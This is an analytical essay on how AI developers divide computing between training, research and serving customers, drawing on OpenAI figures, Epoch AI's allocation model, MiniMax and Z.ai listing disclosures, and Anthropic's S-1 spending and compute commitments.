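In 2025, OpenAI earned about $1.50 of revenue for each dollar it spent on inference. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that 40% to 50% of inference went to free users, so OpenAI earned nearly $3 for each dollar it spent on inference for paying customers. These are averages, but the choice of how to divide computing depends on the return from additional spending. When demand exceeds capacity, an extra chip lets the company accept customers it would otherwise turn away, but when demand is low, the chip earns nothing. The return on research is even harder to estimate because it arrives later and shrinks if a competitor releases a better model first.

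OpenAI has published some evidence of how easily chips move between uses. In August 2026, it placed security restrictions on work with Astra, then its newest model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These chips stayed within research, so the episode doesn't show how easily OpenAI moves chips between research and customers.

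Computing used for training can also substitute for computing used to answer users, and vice versa. Training a small model for longer than usual raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each later answer. Distillation, in which a large model's outputs train a smaller one, has the same effect. Conversely, a weaker model can match a stronger one by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and keeping the best.

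Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this substitution to predict the best split. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If it can use ten times as much for training and then run the model with a tenth of the computing, its total falls from 101 units to 20 and users notice no difference. A developer that starts with 100 units for training and 1 for inference can reach the same total by cutting training to 10 units and raising inference to 10. In this example, total computing is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts.

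The exchange rate need not be one for one. Say that increasing training by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) allows a cut in inference of α orders of magnitude. With T spent on training and S on serving users, a shift of size x changes the total to:

T × 10^(βx) + S × 10^(−αx)

At the split that uses the least total computing, a very small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged. This requires βT = αS, so training should take α ÷ (α + β) of all computing. If a tenfold increase in training computing cuts inference computing a hundredfold, α is 2 and β is 1, so training should take two-thirds.

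Epoch AI checks this with an example of 300 units of computing, split between training and inference. If the split is equal, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26%) and cutting inference by 0.2 (about 37%) reduces the total to 283 units. If training starts with 200 units and inference with 100, the same change raises the total to 315.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) estimates how far each technique can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Applying the formula to those estimates gives these shares.

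| Technique | Orders of magnitude in training | Orders of magnitude in inference | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing parameters a model can do without) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Searching ahead through possible moves in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Sampling many answers that are costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

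These shares are approximate because the formula uses the exchange rate at the developer's current position, while Villalobos measured the full range of each technique. Still, a very lopsided split is unlikely. For training to take ten times as much computing as inference, or a tenth as much, α would have to be at least ten times β or at most a tenth of it.

### Whether OpenAI's spending fits the theory

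Epoch AI originally relied on Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much computing in training as in inference. Training one model therefore took about as much computing as serving users for a year.

The spending data fit less neatly, and the result depends on what counts as training:

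- Final runs alone took 22% of the 2024 money spent on final runs and inference together.
- All development compute took 74% of the 2024 total.
- All development compute took somewhere between 45% and 62% of the 2025 total, and perhaps more.

Epoch AI's main prediction holds, because none of these splits is uneven by a factor of ten, but that is an easy test to pass. Both figures for 2024 fall outside the table's range of 37% to 67%, and only the figure for 2025 falls mostly inside it.

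The theory fits final runs better than it fits research. The formula describes how a larger final run can reduce the cost of serving that model, but it does not cover how much to spend on research. An experiment that discovers a better training method can make both the next final run and its inference cheaper, and it may help several later models as well.

Because OpenAI is growing so fast, development's share of compute spending also depends on which years are compared. The $5 billion spent on development compute in 2024 produced many of the models that customers used in 2025. If that $5 billion is added to the $8.8 billion spent on inference in 2025, development accounts for 36% of the total, half its share for 2024 alone.

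Epoch AI acknowledges that real developers can't predict demand as well as its model assumes. OpenAI, for example, rushed to buy capacity in 2025 when more people used its products than it had planned for. That unexpected demand is at least part of the reason its budget moved towards an even split, so the closer match in 2025 is weak evidence that OpenAI was minimizing its costs in the way the theory describes. A developer may also run out of ways to cut inference costs by spending more on training. Once its models are as cheap to run as it can make them, further growth in demand will raise inference spending whatever it does in training.

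### Coding agents as a research cost

Since early 2026, OpenAI's researchers have used large amounts of computing to run coding agents, AI models that write programs, launch experiments and fix errors with little supervision. This use fits neither side of this division. OpenAI says that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 each.

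According to Willison (2026), the median in OpenAI's chart was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July. Willison guesses that staff had by then gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to researchers' usage and found a similar pace.

Over a year of 250 working days, $600 of inference a day comes to $150,000. That is about half the average base salary at OpenAI in 2025, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate at $310,000 from visa filings. For a heavy user whose agents run $7,000 of inference a day, the yearly total is $1.75 million, far more than the researcher's salary.

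The total is probably still a small part of the computing budget. By OpenAI's two figures, a tenth of its researchers use $7,000 or more a day and another 40% use at least $600, so the average across all researchers is at least $940. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, they would use at least $470 million a year, or about 1% of a $50 billion budget. The true average could be several times higher, but these figures are based on customer prices, which include OpenAI's profit margin, so the chips cost OpenAI less. Three more doublings would raise the minimum from about 1% to 8% of the budget.

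Agents blur the line between inference and research because they are trained models generating text, as they would for a customer. The company totals count inference as the cost of serving users, so an agent that debugs a training run belongs under development compute even though the chips are doing inference. Synthetic data and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning raise the same problem. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference on AI policy depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or in their own training programs. OpenAI's published totals don't separate these two uses.

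Some of OpenAI's internal use, such as that by its lawyers and recruiters, is neither research nor service to customers and could reasonably be classed as administration. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, its coding agent.

The experiments that research agents make possible may use more computing than the agents themselves. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although it notes that its available computing had also grown. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually use 5–10% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

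## What the stock market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

The estimate that OpenAI spent about a tenth of its development compute on final runs in 2024 relies on leaked documents and covers only one company. Two Chinese developers have since published better data because they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, listed on January 8 under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language, video and speech models, planned to start trading the next day and raise up to $540 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026).

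To list their shares, MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts, which separate spending on computing for research from spending on computing for customers. Both companies have also released most of their models publicly, so outsiders can estimate how much of the research spending went to final training runs.

MiniMax reports its development compute as "cloud services expenses related to training", which cover experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as well as training itself. It spent $4 million on this in 2022, $47 million in 2023, $141 million in 2024 and $142 million in the first nine months of 2025. This should be nearly all of its spending on development compute, because it rents its chips. According to MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*, all the property and equipment it owned in September 2025 was worth $1.1 million, less than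 the price of 50 H100s at $25,000 each.

### How Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs

As in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the models it released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 through September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 through June 2025 with models released from October 2024 through September 2025.

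The cost estimates use FLOP counts taken mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted to dollars with the usual formula, using the peak speed of an H800. Because the utilization and rental price weren't known, the calculation was run 50,000 times with values drawn at random. The table shows the 10th and 90th percentiles of each input.

| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 35% |
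| Utilization in reinforcement learning, according to the main text | 5% | 20% |
| Utilization in reinforcement learning, according to the appendix | 1% | 10% |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training cost about $2.6 million at the middle of these ranges, $1.2 million with the most favorable combination in the table, and $5.6 million with the least favorable. In each of the 50,000 calculations, Denain and Wu applied the same price and utilization to every model because they assumed that these depend mostly on market conditions at the time. Errors on different models therefore can't cancel out, which makes the final uncertainty wider and probably more realistic.

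The article doesn't make clear which of the two ranges for reinforcement learning produced the published results. The choice could matter because the appendix range makes each FLOP of reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of a model's FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, switching to the appendix range would raise the cost of the whole run by about 23%. A company that appeared to spend 12% of its development compute on final runs would then have spent about 15%.

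### The results and the periods they cover

Denain and Wu put spending on development compute at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. They attribute 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's to final training runs, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's.

The $141 million is MiniMax's bill for the calendar year 2024, which doesn't match the period they describe. For October 2024 through September 2025, MiniMax's accounts give $180 million: $37.5 million for the last quarter of 2024 and $142.4 million for the following nine months. The $37.5 million is slightly less reliable because it comes from subtracting the first nine months of 2024 from the full year, and MiniMax's accountants only reviewed those nine months, which is a weaker check than an audit.

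The 22.6% is probably a share of the $180 million, which would put MiniMax's final runs at $41 million. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, a video model, cost $18 million. That is 44% of the $41 million, and they describe the share as about 40%. If the total were $141 million, the final runs would have cost $32 million and Hailuo 02 would account for 56% of them. So the 22.6% seems to be right, and the dollar figure next to it seems to belong to a different year.

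At $2.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, $41 million buys about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By this rough calculation, MiniMax's final runs for a year of releases combined used less computation than GPT-4's single run.

Z.ai's $216 million may have the same problem. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending gives a lower figure, $183 million, mainly because it covers only January through June 2025, while Denain and Wu describe the full year ending that June. But if both figures were right, Z.ai would have spent $33 million on development compute in the second half of 2024 and more than five times as much in the next six months.

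A better explanation is that the $216 million is also the total for 2024. GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026), a Chinese broker's report, puts Z.ai's computing fees for the first half of 2025 at 1.15 billion yuan, or $160 million at the exchange rate Denain and Wu used. That was 72% of Z.ai's research and development expenses. The $216 million is 71% of those expenses for 2024, but 53% for the twelve months through June 2025. If the share stayed at about 71%, Z.ai spent roughly $290 million on computing in those twelve months, and 12.3% of that would be $36 million instead of $27 million.

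Z.ai's figure also leaves out some computing, because it includes fees to outside suppliers but not the cost of equipment that Z.ai owned or leased. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* says that the company mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 and recorded it as capital expenditure, then switched in 2025 to buying computing as a service. Computing fees therefore understate its development compute in 2024 and overstate the growth afterwards. Z.ai recorded about $38 million of depreciation on property and equipment in 2024. If all of that were development compute, and the amount were similar in the study period, the share of final runs would fall from 12.3% to about 11%.

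None of these corrections threatens the main finding that final runs took a minority of development compute at both companies.

### How one video model moves MiniMax's figure

Hailuo 02 is the largest source of uncertainty in MiniMax's share. MiniMax hasn't disclosed enough to calculate the model's training computation, so Denain and Wu's 90% interval for its cost is wide, from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million.

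They defend the median by noting that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more to their business. This is weak support, because MiniMax earned even more from the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version, and the cost of training the models behind them can't be inferred from that revenue.

Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final runs cost about $22 million, or 12.2% of the $180 million. The estimate for Hailuo 02 then changes the total as follows:

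| Assumed cost of Hailuo 02 | All final runs | Share of development compute |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $27 million | 15% |
| $18 million | $40 million | 22% |
| $51 million | $73 million | 41% |

Denain and Wu acknowledge that the 12.2% isn't a fair estimate for MiniMax's other models, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still includes the experiments behind them. If video research took a third of the development budget, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the other models' final runs would make up 18% of the remaining budget.

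### Whether followers spend a larger share on final runs

Denain and Wu use the three companies to test the prediction that developers that are catching up spend a larger share of their development compute on final runs than leaders do. These developers should need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leader's publications, from rumors or by studying how its models behave, and because even knowing that something is possible helps.

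MiniMax fits the prediction, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers to train on, so it may also have had more help than most followers. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's.

Three companies are too few to settle the question, and even the apparent difference between them is uncertain. The 90% interval for MiniMax without Hailuo is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the shares of both other companies. OpenAI's share depends heavily on whether the period includes GPT-4.5. MiniMax also trains separate models for text, video and speech, so either its mix of products or its position behind the leaders could explain its higher share.

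The prediction itself is also flawed, because what a follower learns can make its final runs cheaper too. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run. If a follower needs only a third of the experiments but its final run still costs $10 million, the run's share of total spending rises from 10% to 25%. But if the leader's methods also let the follower train an equally good model for a third of the price, the share stays at 10%, even though the follower caught up for a third of the money. Z.ai could therefore have a low share even if it caught up cheaply through imitation. A better test would compare how much each company spent in total to reach the same level of ability.

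The difference in total spending is much clearer than the difference in shares. OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024, about 28 times MiniMax's $180 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### What the companies spent in total

The accounts also show how much of each company's total spending went to computing. The figures below cover operating costs, including shares granted to employees. Z.ai's inference and staff figures come from Epoch AI.

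| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute | $142 million (50%) | $160 million (55%) |
| Inference for users | $38 million (13%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $50 million (18%) | $72 million (25%) |
| Other | $52 million (18%) | $48 million (17%) |
| Total | $283 million | $289 million |
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |

Epoch AI gives higher totals than the ones here, at $314 million for MiniMax and $312 million for Z.ai. For MiniMax, it seems to have mistakenly added $31 million of interest and investment gains to the costs. For Z.ai, its total and its figure for development compute are both about $23 million higher, probably because both figures include the same extra item.

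These differences don't affect the conclusion in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* that AI companies spend more on computing than on everything else combined. By the figures above, development and inference together took 64% of MiniMax's spending and 58% of Z.ai's. But the article puts expenses at two to three times revenue, which is too low for these two companies. MiniMax spent $5.30 for every dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent about $11.

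Z.ai earns more than 80% of its revenue by installing its models on customers' own systems, according to GF Securities. Most of those customers supply the computing themselves, which is why Z.ai spent little on inference. MiniMax runs its own consumer apps and pays for the chips that serve their users. It also spent $36 million on promotion, which makes up most of its "other" costs.

MiniMax spent 79% of its computing budget on development and Z.ai spent about 95%, compared with somewhere between 45% and 62% at OpenAI in 2025. A developer has to pay for research before it has many customers, so this share should fall as the two companies grow.

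MiniMax's reported losses are a poor guide to these costs. It lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice its total operating costs. But $313 million of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge, which MiniMax recorded because its higher valuation made its investors' preferred shares worth more.

MiniMax's spending on training rose 38% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025, while its revenue rose 175%. As a result, training spending fell from 530% of revenue to 266%. MiniMax credits more efficient training, but the fall is weak evidence of that because it came from revenue growth.

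Z.ai's revenue has since grown much faster than its research costs. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, while research and development expenses rose 34% to 2.13 billion yuan. Relative to revenue, those expenses, which include staff as well as computing, fell from 8.4 times to 2.2 times. MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $116.6 million in the same half-year, but its adjusted net loss more than doubled, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

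Z.ai's research therefore still costs more than twice what the company earns, even before the cost of serving customers. Both companies are now seeking second listings in mainland China. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) attributes this partly to the rising cost of computing and model training.

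## Anthropic's spending set against its revenue and expected returns

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 55 times what MiniMax spent in the first nine months of 2025. The figure comes from a November 2 amendment to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The original filing appeared on October 26 with accounts up to June.

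### Compute and revenue since 2023

Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, by You's estimate, but its revenue has recently grown much faster. In early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. This fell to $0.48 by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to $0.58 in the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
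|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.51 | −$5.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $0.72 | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | −$0.6 billion |

The 2025 row uses Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. The computing figure for the first quarter of 2026 is also an estimate, which assumes that computing made up 53% of all costs, as it did in the second quarter.

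These ratios make Anthropic look somewhat better than OpenAI. On sales through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it was short of computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than capacity booked years ahead. The quarter's costs also included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

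If short-term capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity, a premium chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion by paying long-term prices. It would then have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion and spent $0.49 on computing per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch also thought the weaker margin was more likely temporary than lasting.

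Less encouragingly, computing costs rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, which is $0.80 of extra computing for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that computing went into models that will earn money later, so one quarter is a weak guide. But falling prices, from cheaper new models and negotiated discounts, also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

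Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it ($21.9 billion) was the same kind of non-cash accounting charge that increased MiniMax's loss. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

### How much goes to developing models

The split in spending between developing models and serving customers is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

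The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay, rather than computing alone. The two figures add up to $12.1 billion. If both were computing costs, Anthropic would have spent $6.5 billion on computing in the first quarter, since it spent $5.6 billion in the second. But all of its first-quarter costs, including staff, came to $6.4 billion.

If Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in the half-year, as the table implies, and $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, the remaining $6.6 billion (73%) went to development. Epoch AI's estimate of that share for 2025 is 60%.

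The $2.4 billion for serving customers also looks low. By Kahn's figures, revenue grew 14-fold in a year while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.4-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in six times as much revenue as before. Better chips and software could explain part of that. Anthropic may also record some inference under other headings, such as marketing, as OpenAI may do for its free users. If serving customers cost twice as much, development took 47% of the computing. Development's true share for early 2026 probably lies between half and three-quarters.

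None of the reports on the filing give the cost of a final training run. Renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so that $6.6 billion would pay for 47 such runs in six months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so final runs were probably a small part of its development compute too.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing in future years, so it does not count as spending yet. In autumn 2026, news reports put Anthropic's commitments at between $475 billion and $900 billion. The figures differed mostly because the reports counted different contracts.

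| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only | Kahn, October 26 |
| $517 billion | Compute deals counted by The Information | Parekh, September 9 |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity | Forlini, October 26 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn, October 26 |
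| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed since September | EconoTimes, November 3 |
| $900.9 billion | The same, a week later | EconoTimes, November 14 |

The September count quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) came before the filing was public. The $750 billion figure in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026) came from a *Wall Street Journal* report on a draft of the filing.

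The largest totals for Anthropic's commitments leave out likely payments under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts these payments at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the November total of $895.4 billion to more than $1 trillion. The range in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) seems to include them, since its $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity is probably an earlier estimate of the same payments.

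New contracts also raised the total. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. Its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and leases for Anthropic Direct, its program of dedicated data centers, add $125.2 billion before interest.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that Anthropic could cancel or that depend on conditions that haven't been met. That leaves about $682 billion. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic must pay even if it leaves the chips idle. The reports don't show how many contracts have such terms, so the $682 billion is an upper limit on the fixed-price obligations that Anthropic can't escape.

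The timing of Anthropic's compute commitments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion is more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at the third quarter's pace, $68 billion.

If computing stays at 58% of revenue, a bill of $70.7 billion requires $122 billion of revenue over those 12 months. Anthropic would reach that if its revenue grew 25% a quarter, about half the 47% growth it achieved in the third quarter. After that, the commitments average $117 billion a year through the end of 2030, which requires about $200 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

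Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover two years of payments at the rate due in the coming year, even with no revenue. It also proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

### When a model is worth its cost

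Training a model is worth its cost if the gross profit it is expected to earn, after paying for inference, exceeds that cost:

monthly revenue × gross margin × months in use > cost

The revenue should include only what the developer would not have earned without the new model.

A developer deciding whether to fund a whole training program should compare the expected profit with the cost of the experiments, the staff and the final run. Once the experiments are finished, the developer can't get that money back, so it should compare the expected profit only with the cost of the final run.

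Take Larkspur, the fictional developer whose final run cost $1 billion at rental prices and whose total development cost, including experiments, staff and data, was $7 billion. If the new model adds $1 billion of revenue a month, it earns the following gross profit:

| Gross margin | 6 months in use | 12 months in use | 18 months in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.4 billion | $4.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
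| 60% | $3.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 80% | $4.8 billion | $9.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

The model earns back the cost of its final run in every case, even at the lowest margin and after only six months. It earns back the full $7 billion in five of the nine cases. A developer can therefore be right to go ahead with every final run and still lose money on its research program as a whole.

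The next model complicates the calculation because it ends sales of the current one. Suppose the margin is 60% and Larkspur can release a successor after six months, again for $7 billion. The successor would bring in $1.5 billion a month for a year, for a gross profit of $10.8 billion. But the old model would have earned another $3.6 billion in its remaining six months, so the successor adds only $7.2 billion, barely more than it cost.

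If a competitor is about to take the old model's customers, Larkspur will lose that $3.6 billion whether or not it builds the successor. The successor is then worth the full $10.8 billion, and Larkspur should clearly build it. Competition can therefore make developers replace their models sooner, even though each model then has less time to earn back its cost. If the successor cost $14 billion, it wouldn't be worth building with or without the competitor.

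### Profit per model

Dario Amodei argues that an AI company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable, because it pays for its next, more expensive model while still collecting revenue from the last one. In the example below, each model earns twice its cost in the year after its development, and the cost of developing a model triples each year until the fourth.

| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
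|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $9 billion | +$9 billion |

The company loses money as long as costs grow by a larger factor each year than the return on a model. Here costs triple each year and each model returns twice what it cost, so the losses continue until costs level off.

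The last model in such a series puts the most money at risk. If the $9 billion model earned only $4.5 billion, its $4.5 billion loss would exceed the $4 billion of profit from both earlier models. Past profits therefore offer investors limited reassurance when each new model costs three times as much as the one before.

The usual reply to Amodei is that models become outdated within months, too soon to earn back their costs. Anthropic's own top models can be superseded quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had all followed by October 2026.

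In the same study as their estimates of OpenAI's margins, Sevilla and colleagues concluded that OpenAI made a gross profit on running GPT-5 but replaced it before that profit could cover the research spending of the months before its release. This conclusion depends on how much of the research spending they attribute to GPT-5, since some of the same experiments probably helped later models.

Company totals avoid that problem. OpenAI's gross profit from all its models in 2025, including new ones, was about $4.3 billion, less than the $5 billion it spent on development compute in 2024.

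Anthropic's results fit Amodei's argument much better. It spent an estimated $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025, and by Kahn's figures it earned a gross profit of $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The true profit may be lower, because the cost of serving customers in those figures looks too low. But even if Anthropic had used all of its roughly $9 billion of computing in that half-year to serve customers, it would have had $7.3 billion left, well above what it spent on development compute in 2025. Some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic finished in 2026, at additional cost, but the margin is wide enough that the 2025 spending very probably paid off.

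Models become outdated within months, but this matters less when customers move to the same company's next model. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. A company is more at risk when a competitor has the better model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that in the third quarter, users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and Anthropic's growth slowed.

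### Why Anthropic spends ahead of its revenue

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's spending is that the company buys more computing as it earns more. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI.

Anthropic's accounts before 2026 do not fit well with the idea that its spending followed its revenue. It was spending $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue, which meant relying on its investors. If spending had simply followed revenue, the ratio would also have stayed roughly constant, but it fell by four-fifths in little more than a year because revenue jumped and Anthropic could not get capacity quickly enough to match it. The $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 does look like a response to revenue, since Anthropic paid extra to get capacity quickly.

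At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much that capacity will earn. To be safe, he said, the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If Anthropic still follows that policy, it expects to earn far more than the $200 billion a year that its long-term commitments seem to require, because that figure would be near the low end of its forecasts. However, it may have relaxed the policy since then.

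Investors' expectations can restrain spending as well as encourage it. In early April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had shown more discipline.

The fear of falling behind is harder to separate from demand. Amodei said at the same summit that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors, but also that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. As late as February 2026, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In April, OpenAI told investors that its larger computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic. A week later, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute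 wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The timing suggests Anthropic was responding to a rival, but its revenue also more than doubled in the same quarter, which would have been reason enough to buy more capacity.

Anthropic may also be spending for the chance to build AI that can automate AI research. Mowshowitz thinks this is the core of its business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

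Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why such AI would increase spending on computing, using a simple model of research:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × development compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the useful work of a research team and computing stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). The researchers now have many more ideas than chips to test them on, so an extra chip speeds up progress more than it did before. In this model, that remains true until computing has also quadrupled, when progress is four times as fast. A developer with better research agents therefore has a reason to buy more chips even if its sales are flat. The exponents are assumptions, but any model in which researchers and chips complement each other leads to the same conclusion.

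This motive would raise the share of computing used for development. Anthropic's share was 60% in 2025 and somewhere between 47% and 73% in early 2026, so the evidence is too rough to show whether it rose.

Expected revenue probably explains Anthropic's commitments best, since no company could sign $900 billion of contracts without expecting enormous sales. Anthropic may expect those sales partly because of automated research. Its current revenue mainly explains how much it can buy at short notice.

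### Whether lenders will keep paying

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to limit the growth of computing soon. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly the full amount, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Anthropic didn't have to borrow this money itself. A company set up solely to finance the chips borrows from investors, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the systems, covers most of what the investors can't recover by selling or re-leasing the systems.

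| Part of the chip loan | Amount | Interest rate | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior part, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The data centers are financed in a similar way. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

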